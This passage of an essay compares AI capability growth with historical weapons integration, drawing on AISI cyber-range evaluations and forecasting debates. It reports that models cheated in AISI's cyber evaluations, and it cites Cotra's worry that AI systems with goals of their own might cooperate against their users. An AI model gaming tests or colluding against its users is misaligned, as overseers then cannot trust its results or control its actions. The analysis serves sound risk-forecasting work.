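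A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Backpropagation* is a method for setting the weights. For each training example, it compares the network's answer with the right one, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had used it to train a network that read handwritten zip codes.

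Ordinary photographs were much harder, and neural networks did badly on them for two decades. Hinton later said that the data sets had been thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. People who were not working on neural networks provided much of the data and computing power that had been missing. In 2007 Nvidia, which made graphics chips for video games, released CUDA, tools for programming the chips to do other calculations. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group presented ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that online workers had labelled by hand.

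From 2010, ImageNet had a yearly competition with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. The competition counted an error when the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

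In 2011, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell only 2.4 points, from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. The next year, AlexNet made a gain that would have taken a little over four years at that pace. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of its trend, compared with 7,000 years for the atomic bomb. Yet within two years, nearly every serious entrant had switched to neural networks.

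| Component | Ready date | Wait to 2012 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 26 |
| General-purpose programming of graphics chips | 2007 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |

The integration lag on these dates is three years, but 1986 is an early date for backpropagation, which at first worked poorly on networks with many layers. Krizhevsky's group also used a simpler kind of unit that trained several times faster, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to keep the network from just memorising its examples. Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012, so counting it as a component cuts the lag to zero. The arrival date could also be 2013, when Google began using a similar network to search people's photographs.

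The data, the training method and the chips each achieved much less alone. The other entrants in the 2012 ImageNet competition trained on the same photographs and still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. LeCun's networks of the 1990s used the training method but lacked the data and the chips. The chips were gaming cards that anyone could buy, so access to them was not enough.

Few researchers in computer vision expected the result. Li had expected more data to transform the field, but she had not built ImageNet with neural networks in mind. By Hinton's later account, it was Sutskever who insisted that a big enough network trained on ImageNet would win. The nearest thing to a published forecast came in 2010 from Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland. They had set a record for reading handwritten digits, which they credited to a network with many layers and units, many altered copies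 of the training images, and graphics cards. This was nearly the same combination two years earlier, though they had used it only on very small images.

At the competition's workshop in October 2012, researchers still argued over whether such a network would also help find objects within a larger scene. About a year later, Ross Girshick and colleagues showed that it did. Vision researchers could hold a new contest every year, whereas European generals argued about the machine gun for decades, partly because they had no battle to settle the question.

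Two of the three parts, including the last major one, came from outside neural network research, and Krizhevsky's group combined them much as Ukrainian volunteers combined racing drones with old grenades.

### Slides, December 2025

In a smaller and less carefully measured example from Ethan Mollick, AI-made slides stayed dull until Google had a better image generator. For his December 2025 essay on One Useful Thing, he gave his book to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and to NotebookLM, a Google product that paired a language model with the new generator, Nano Banana Pro. Both summarised the book, so the difference lay in how they made the slides. With other material, NotebookLM could make slides in styles from hand-drawn sketches to 1980s punk.

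The planning ability existed more than a year before the image generator. Google owned both, so the integration lag was a few weeks at most. The last component came from outside the language model but from within the same company, so the case looks more like Atlas after 1954 than like AlexNet.

Mollick concludes, "don't watch the benchmarks. Watch the bottlenecks." His own essay gives some reason to doubt his claim that breakthroughs will come with little warning. He tests image generators by asking for a picture of an otter using wifi on a plane, and he shows a crude attempt from 2021 beside the polished new ones. Anyone keeping such a record could see the pictures improving, but it was hard to know how good they had to be before a company could use them for slides full of text. The long-range rocket had to pass a similar threshold before it could cross the Atlantic.

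It can also be hard to tell which part will hold back the rest. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, took two days to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous summaries of medical evidence. The researchers estimated that this would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The model still could not email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person had to finish the job. Similarly, drugs that are discovered faster must still go through clinical trials, which need patients and time. A better model would not shorten those trials much, just as better generators would not have fixed London's electricity supply.

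Watching is easier with a number to follow. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one. They express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and then take the spread of those scores as a "jaggedness index". A model that is equally good or bad at everything scores zero. Their worked example compares two versions of Google's Gemini:

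| Model | Mathematics exam | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

The weaker skill improved about five times as much as the stronger one within one family of models. With only two tasks, however, the index is half the gap between the two scores. The human average for mathematics also comes from strong students who had qualified for the exam, while the average for the puzzles comes from ordinary people. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration.

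### A 32-step network attack, 2026

Morris and colleagues also point out that complicated harmful acts, such as attacks on computer networks, rarely depend on one narrow skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well models combine skills by using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

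In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported ten attempts each by two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

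Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the later version finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

AISI's reports give no evidence that a new component was added from outside. Mythos Preview completed more of the same steps within the same budget of 100 million *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The separate skills had also been visibly improving. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them.

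### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has n steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability p, each step is independent of the others, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then:

P = pⁿ

The average number of steps completed before the first failure is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). For 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
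| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete a task of 32 independent steps only about 3 percent of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 98 percent is a modest gain, but it makes the model about fifteen times as likely to complete the whole task.

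Steady improvement on each step therefore produces slow gains on the whole task at first, then fast ones. Suppose the failure rate per step begins at 20 percent and halves every six months. Measured at six-month intervals over two years, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from under 0.1 percent to 3, 19, 44 and then 67 percent. Ten attempts at the 3 percent stage would all fail about 70 percent of the time. A year later, with the same rate of progress, ten attempts would typically produce four or five successes.

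Morris and colleagues mention a related dispute about *emergent abilities*, skills that seem to appear abruptly in larger models and that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones. Critics replied that the abruptness comes from how researchers score the tests. An all-or-nothing score on a 32-step task illustrates their point, because the average number of steps completed rises much more smoothly. But the owner of a network cares a great deal about whether an attacker completes the whole attack, so the jump in the score still matters even if the underlying abilities improved gradually.

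### Where the arithmetic breaks down

AISI's averages allow a rough check of the formula. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step and a finish in about 22 percent of attempts, but it finished none of its ten. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies about 97.6 percent per step and a finish in about 46 percent of attempts, but it finished 30 percent. Either shortfall could be due to chance, but harder steps near the end would explain why both models finished less often than the formula predicts.

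When some steps are much less reliable than others, improving the weakest can matter far more than improving the rest. If 31 steps succeed 99.9 percent of the time and one succeeds 10 percent of the time, the chance of finishing is just under 10 percent. Perfecting the 31 reliable steps would add less than half a percentage point, while bringing the weak step, the reverse salient, up to 99.9 percent would raise the chance to about 97 percent.

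AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the next step was too hard or the model was losing track of a long plan. If it was losing track, success rates would fall as an attempt went on, even if no single step was especially difficult.

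The formula also assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but a model can often retry until its budget runs out. If each step has a 90 percent success rate, a second independent try raises that rate to 99 percent and the chance of finishing from 3 to 72 percent. AISI found that models kept completing more steps as their token budget grew, right up to the 100 million limit. Some apparent progress between models may therefore come from better use of retries, and a larger budget can raise the same model's score.

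Steps can also succeed or fail together, because a model's understanding of the network at the start may affect many later steps. In the extreme case, a model gets every step right in nine attempts out of ten and every step wrong in the other. Its success rate per step is 90 percent, but it finishes 90 percent of attempts, instead of the 3 percent expected if steps failed independently. Models can also skip steps by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed attempt does not always mean that the model did every step.

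### Zero Energy, December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives 15.4 hours and $168 for the typical run.

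The 32-step formula does not apply directly, because a network without a planted route has no fixed number of steps. But going from no successes to twelve out of twelve is a steeper change than small gains at every step would normally produce. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This looks more like a lagging ability catching up than the gradual improvement behind The Last Ones. OpenAI still produced the ability by training a new model, not by attaching a separate part.

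The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against a network with a competent security team.

The Zero Energy result is better evidence about forecasting. AISI probably watches these skills as closely as anyone outside the AI companies. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, and the next models beat both trends. Even so, Engadget reports, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI took five months to design,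 build and secure the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

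## Does the comparison with weapons hold for uneven AI capabilities?

Several writers have described AI in ways that recall the missile or the carrier, but nobody seems to have published the full comparison. Mollick comes closest in One Useful Thing, where he applies Hughes's reverse salient to AI, but he does not discuss weapons. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews reasons to expect a sudden jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person in all areas. It uses guns and nuclear weapons as examples only when asking whether a jump in performance brings a jump in value. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, describes a view of general intelligence as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

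Writers who compare AI with a weapon usually choose the atomic bomb. One of them, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds the parallel partly useful but spends much of the essay on its limits. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses a longer span of weapons history to argue that societies and technologies shape each other, and he calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic.

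Put together, these pieces make an argument that goes further than any of the writers did:

1. AI capabilities are uneven.
2. Serious harm requires several of them working together.
3. Some of these are already strong and are waiting for the rest.
4. When the last one arrives, the combined ability may appear quickly.
5. Observers have often missed such combinations.

If all five are true, a period without disaster is weak evidence that AI is safe.

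### Is the unevenness real, and will it last?

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk she gave in Berkeley in October 2025, argued that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things for a long time. Helen Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University. One of her examples is a group of models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions in 2024, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Such examples go out of date quickly. Her reasons for expecting unevenness should last longer, because they concern the tasks more than any particular model:

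| What differs between tasks | Easier for AI | Harder for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the result | Mathematics, computer code | Business strategy, arranging a child's summer camps |
| Giving the AI the background | A program, which is all text | A university's grant accounts, spread over several websites and some outdated documents |
| Hostile people | A scientist's own research | Military work, anything open to the public internet |
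| Physical work | Mixing and measuring new powders or liquids | Building and adjusting one-off laboratory equipment |

The first row reflects how companies train recent models. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for good answers, so it works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use for business strategy, because it may take years to find out whether a strategy was good.

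The last row matters most for weapons. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own parts, and on her last visit to his lab she saw a takeout container taped to the equipment. She doubts that an AI system without hands-on experience could advise him as well as an older colleague could on a video call.

Others expect AI to overcome its weaknesses. Some think AI will soon automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at, and Toner says they may be right. Mollick discusses an image by Tomas Pueyo in which AI stays uneven but improves until even its weakest skills exceed human ability. Mollick replies that language models cannot remember and learn new tasks permanently, and that this may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

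The evidence is mixed on whether AI capabilities are becoming more uneven. The jaggedness index for Google's Gemini fell between two versions, but on only two tests. Coey (*On Jaggedness*, 2026) thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, but he gives no measurements.

Coey defines jaggedness relative to humans and points out that humans are also uneven relative to one another, so the unevenness might come partly from the choice of comparison. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which looks extremely jagged beside an accountant, to point out that machines that beat people at arithmetic did not replace accountants.

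However, the argument does not depend on comparing AI with humans. Both weapons and AI systems can be judged by what a task requires. The V-2 fell short because it could not carry a heavy enough warhead far enough. Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a flaw, exploit it, move between machines and avoid detection, and an AI system may do some of these easily and fail at others. Stated in terms of task requirements, the first premise holds for today's systems, and Toner gives good reasons to expect it to hold for some years, particularly for tasks that involve physical work or hostile people.

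### Does harm need several capabilities at once?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind broadly accept the second premise in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They write that the dangers they focus on depend on carrying out complex plans, which requires reliable performance. If a model suddenly improves at one narrow skill, they expect its other skills to limit the harm it can do.

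Some of the requirements also lie outside the model. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an imaginary trial in which AI talks random high school students through making smallpox. The students would need DNA fragments as well as instructions, so the AI would have to help them order the fragments and get past the supplier's identity checks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would rather tighten those checks than pause AI development, although he says he has low confidence in this view. Governments take a similar approach to nuclear weapons by restricting access to enriched uranium and plutonium.

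Other harms don't require a combination of capabilities. Coey distinguishes tasks where one success is enough from tasks where one failure can be catastrophic. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many wrong ones came before it. If a chatbot contributes to a user's psychosis, that single conversation can do terrible damage, even if the chatbot behaves well with everyone else.

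Coey also worries about a system that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging why someone is asking. Such a system may be more dangerous because it lacks an ability, whereas a missile with a missing component was harmless. The second premise therefore applies to long, complicated acts such as a large cyberattack or a takeover of institutions, but not to many other things that can go wrong with AI.

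### Are strong capabilities waiting?

A rocket had limited military use without a warhead, but most strong AI skills are already in use. Millions of people have tried models that write code, so outsiders have far more information about them than anyone had about rocket engines in 1950. Shah and colleagues point out that when a company releases a model in stages, users often discover abilities the company missed.

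An AI skill can exist but remain too expensive for wide use until its price falls. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. They list recent achievements that they say were possible only at great expense, including the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If costs fell fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These figures are projections from recent trends, and the researchers note that demand for larger models could absorb much of the gain. The parts of small drones also became cheap before any army took much interest in them.

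A person can also supply the missing skill. Coey models a job as a chain of tasks whose success rates multiply, and assumes that each task can go to whoever does it better. Suppose a job has four tasks with these success rates:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 (each) | Task 4 | Whole job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Person alone | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| AI does tasks 1 to 3, person does task 4 | 99% | 90% | 87% |

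A person and an AI who cover each other's weaknesses can usually do a job that neither could do reliably alone. Coey is writing about ordinary work, and he notes that some jobs are too messy to divide. The same reasoning would apply to a criminal who could do the one thing the AI could not. An ability that seems to require a better model may therefore already be available to somebody with the right skills.

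### Does the last component bring a sudden jump?

Shah and colleagues make the most careful case against sudden jumps. They plan on what they call *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They give four reasons for the assumption:

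1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve.
2. Scores on broad tests, which cover many skills, have risen fairly predictably with computing power.
3. Narrow skills sometimes jump, but rarely from guessing to over 90 percent accuracy. The two examples they name, a set of arithmetic word problems and a reasoning puzzle, both involved about ten times as much training computation.
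4. Specific proposals for how a future jump might happen seem unlikely to them.

The first reason relies on AI Impacts' collection of historical jumps, so the two groups' agreement that jumps are rare counts as only one piece of evidence. The second and third reasons are stronger because they come from tests of AI itself.

Shah and colleagues also explain why a breakthrough on one problem usually doesn't advance the whole field. When progress depends on solving several problems, solving one leaves the next as the bottleneck. This is the same idea as the reverse salient, but it leads them to expect smooth progress.

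A simple model shows when the comparison holds. Suppose a system has four components, each scored out of 100, and is only as good as its worst one. If the scores are 40, 35, 30 and 20, perfecting the worst component raises the system from 20 to 30. If the scores are 90, 85, 80 and 20, the same improvement raises it from 20 to 80. The jump equals the gap between the worst component and the second worst, so a larger jump is possible in a very uneven system.

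This weakens their view that a narrow surprise is usually tolerable. Such a surprise is tolerable when other components are lagging, as the rocket and the re-entry body were when tests showed in 1954 that a light hydrogen bomb worked, but it is much more dangerous when it fills the only remaining gap.

Shah and colleagues find thresholds the most compelling part of the opposing case. They accept that thresholds exist, for instance in how coherently a model must reason before a new technique helps it. But thresholds are common in other technologies too, and large jumps are still rare there, so Shah and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal.

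*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably." Its first example is nuclear fission. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and a small change in the average number that go on to split another atom makes an enormous difference. If the average is 0.99, a thousand neutrons will have almost died out after a thousand rounds. If it is 1.01, they will have become about 21 million.

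Fission is a feedback loop rather than a combination of components, so the website's second example, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, is a closer parallel. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzees' but have much the same parts. The writers suggest that several abilities may each have had to become good enough before people could build a civilisation, and that AI may lack only long-term memory or continuous learning. They admit that nobody knows what the threshold was. The example shows that a threshold is possible but gives little reason to think that AI is near one.

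AI Impacts offers an economic argument against expecting jumps in value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The new gun would therefore be far more expensive, and value for money would hardly change. This argument assumes that people know where the threshold is and are trying to reach it. The Air Force after 1954 fits that assumption well, but the racing drone does not, because nobody was improving it as a weapon.

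The exception that most worries Shah and colleagues resembles the drone. Someone outside an AI company might find a new way of using models already on the market, for example by adding software that lets the models check their own work or use tools. If it worked well, many people would gain abilities that no company had tested for safety.

The leap between OpenAI's models on AISI's Zero Energy test may also challenge approximate continuity. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much computing power and research effort OpenAI had added, because Shah and colleagues measure jumps against those inputs. Their assumption also allows for very fast progress in calendar time, since AI that automates research would add to the research effort. Progress that was smooth relative to those inputs could still be too fast for an army or a company that has to respond within months.

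### Do observers miss these combinations?

The historical record supports a weaker version of the fifth premise. Forecasters often identified the right combination but could rarely predict when it would arrive.

Considering only the people who dismissed the missile would be misleading, because people have often predicted AI too early. Shah and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They also cite a study of 95 predictions made before 2015, in which experts' predictions were no more consistent than anyone else's and many put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away.

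The arrival of a dangerous AI system may also be harder to notice than that of an atomic bomb. According to the Modern War Institute essay, paper filters on American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test in 1949. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. There is no comparable way to detect advances in AI, so one made inside a company could go unrecognised for some time.

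### The case for slow integration

Narayanan argues that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. An AI system that books travel or manages a warehouse has to learn from its mistakes in real organisations, and those mistakes cost money. Jobs are also bundles of tasks, so when AI takes over some tasks, the job shifts towards the rest. He expects the economy to change drastically, but over decades. In the Irish Times article, the economist Alex Imas makes a similar point about bundles of tasks.

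History gives him good support, since both the electric motor and the machine gun took decades to change the organisations that used them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replies that she and Narayanan are asking different questions. Narayanan asks when AI will have changed almost every workplace, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, while she asks when somebody will first use it to cause a catastrophe. Criminals don't wait for regulators or cautious customers, so the first catastrophic use could come long before general adoption.

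Her distinction fits the history. Colonial forces used the machine gun decisively long before European armies reorganised around it, and volunteers took up explosive drones before the best-funded armies did. In the same conversation, Narayanan said the world was in "a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. That claim has become harder to support since AISI's 2026 results, although its test networks had no human defenders.

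His answer to the smallpox example is that testing should show how close AI is getting, so that governments can respond gradually. Cotra doubts that the warnings will come early enough, particularly if companies use their best systems mainly in-house to speed up AI research. She suggested that companies disclose how much authority their systems have internally, and Narayanan strongly agreed.

### How AI differs from a weapon

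The components of a weapon came from separate laboratories and could succeed or fail independently. Many AI skills are not independent in this way, because one training run can improve a model's mathematics, coding and reading together. Shah and colleagues cite research in which a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. The comparison therefore works better for a model combined with its tools, its users and the materials they need than for the skills inside one model.

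| | Weapons | AI systems | Likely effect on the integration lag for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making more of them | Factories, over years | Copying a file, if there are enough computers | Shorter |
| Improving the parts | Usually one part at a time | One training run can improve many skills | Shorter |
| Combining the parts | Officers and engineers, by trial and error | The AI system may do some of this | Shorter |
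| Physical work | Essential | Essential for some harms, irrelevant to others | Depends on the harm |
| Opposition | An enemy's forces | Institutions, safeguards and defenders with similar tools | Longer |

The United States needed years to build a large missile force after the first Atlas went on alert, but a company can put a new AI model on all of its available computers within hours. AI Impacts objects that this is true of all software and rarely causes a jump in capability, because the new program is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces. On this view, copying can amplify a jump but cannot start one. That seems right, but the number of copies matters a great deal for weapons, since the first few Atlas missiles added little to the bomber force.

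Combining the parts was often the slowest step in the historical cases, as it was with radar on American carriers. Coey suggests that an AI system could learn to divide up a task by itself and call in a person only when the person would do better. This would shorten the search for a method, at least for work done entirely on computers. The system would struggle with work like the grant accounts in Toner's example, where her colleague has to know which documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Toner doubts that an AI system built for this at Georgetown would be much use elsewhere.

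Physical work would slow some harms, as it slowed the missile. Another Modern War Institute article argues that even with AGI, turning an idea into a weapon in service would still require laboratories, production lines, test ranges and combat data. This applies to a new kind of missile or submarine detector, but it gives little protection against a cyberattack, which needs no factory.

Weapons met armed opponents, while a harmful AI system would meet several kinds of resistance, including from its developer. Developers can monitor how people use a model or limit its strongest abilities to approved customers. These measures have no good parallel in the drone case, where anyone could buy the parts. The measures stop working once a company publishes a model for anyone to download or somebody steals it.

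Defenders can use AI as well. Narayanan points to the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA ended in 2016 after two years. Competing programs had to defend a complex system without human help and respond within seconds. He regrets that nobody repeated it, since regular contests could show whether attackers or defenders were gaining an advantage. Cotra replies that AI systems with goals of their own might cooperate against the people relying on them. No weapon in the historical cases could decide to act against its users, so the history offers no guidance on that possibility.

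Jedlička criticises forecasts in which AI gradually takes control of society without meeting organised opposition. He quotes the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. British generals rejected tank units, for example, but the German army adopted them. Opposition in one country would slow AI less if its rivals carried on. Jedlička also expects trouble before advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming.

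### Which waits are the better guide

Which comparison is the better guide depends on who combines the parts. For changes to ordinary work across an economy, the electric motor is the closest case, because millions of people have to reorganise what they do. It suggests that such changes take decades after the first useful component appears, and up to ten years after the last.

The Atlas missile after 1954, with its integration lag of about a year, is a better comparison for a deliberate project by a government or a large company. AI companies that treat a weakness as a reverse salient, a lagging component that holds back the whole system, also know which component they are trying to fix.

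The FPV drone is the best comparison for harm by a small group using tools that anyone can buy. Its hardware was ready roughly eight years before anyone made it into a weapon, only because nobody with enough skill had a strong reason to try. Once Ukraine's volunteers had a reason, they did it in about a year.

The longest waits in the historical table are a poor guide for AI, because they depend so heavily on which components the historian lists.

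These cases cannot be used to estimate a probability, because nobody has counted the combinations that never came about. The missing count matters when judging what a period without harm means. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a dangerous combination is equally likely to be one component short or impossible, and that harm would follow as soon as the component arrived.

| Chance that the missing component arrives in any year | Belief that the combination is one component short, after three quiet years |
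| --- | --- |
| 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 11% |

Three quiet years hardly change the starting belief of 50 percent if the missing component is slow to arrive, but they are fairly strong evidence of safety if it arrives quickly. The conclusion that calm is weak evidence therefore assumes a slow rate of arrival, and the history of weapons does not show what that rate is for AI.

The cases also give no basis for predicting a date. Weapons forecasters struggled to name the last component, and for AI even the list of components is unsettled. Besides Mollick's candidates, it could include reliability over long tasks or something nobody has named. The historical lags are also measured in years of human work, which AI may speed up. If AI made that work ten times faster, a two-year lag would shrink to about ten weeks, except for any time people spent building things, running trials or persuading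 an institution to change.
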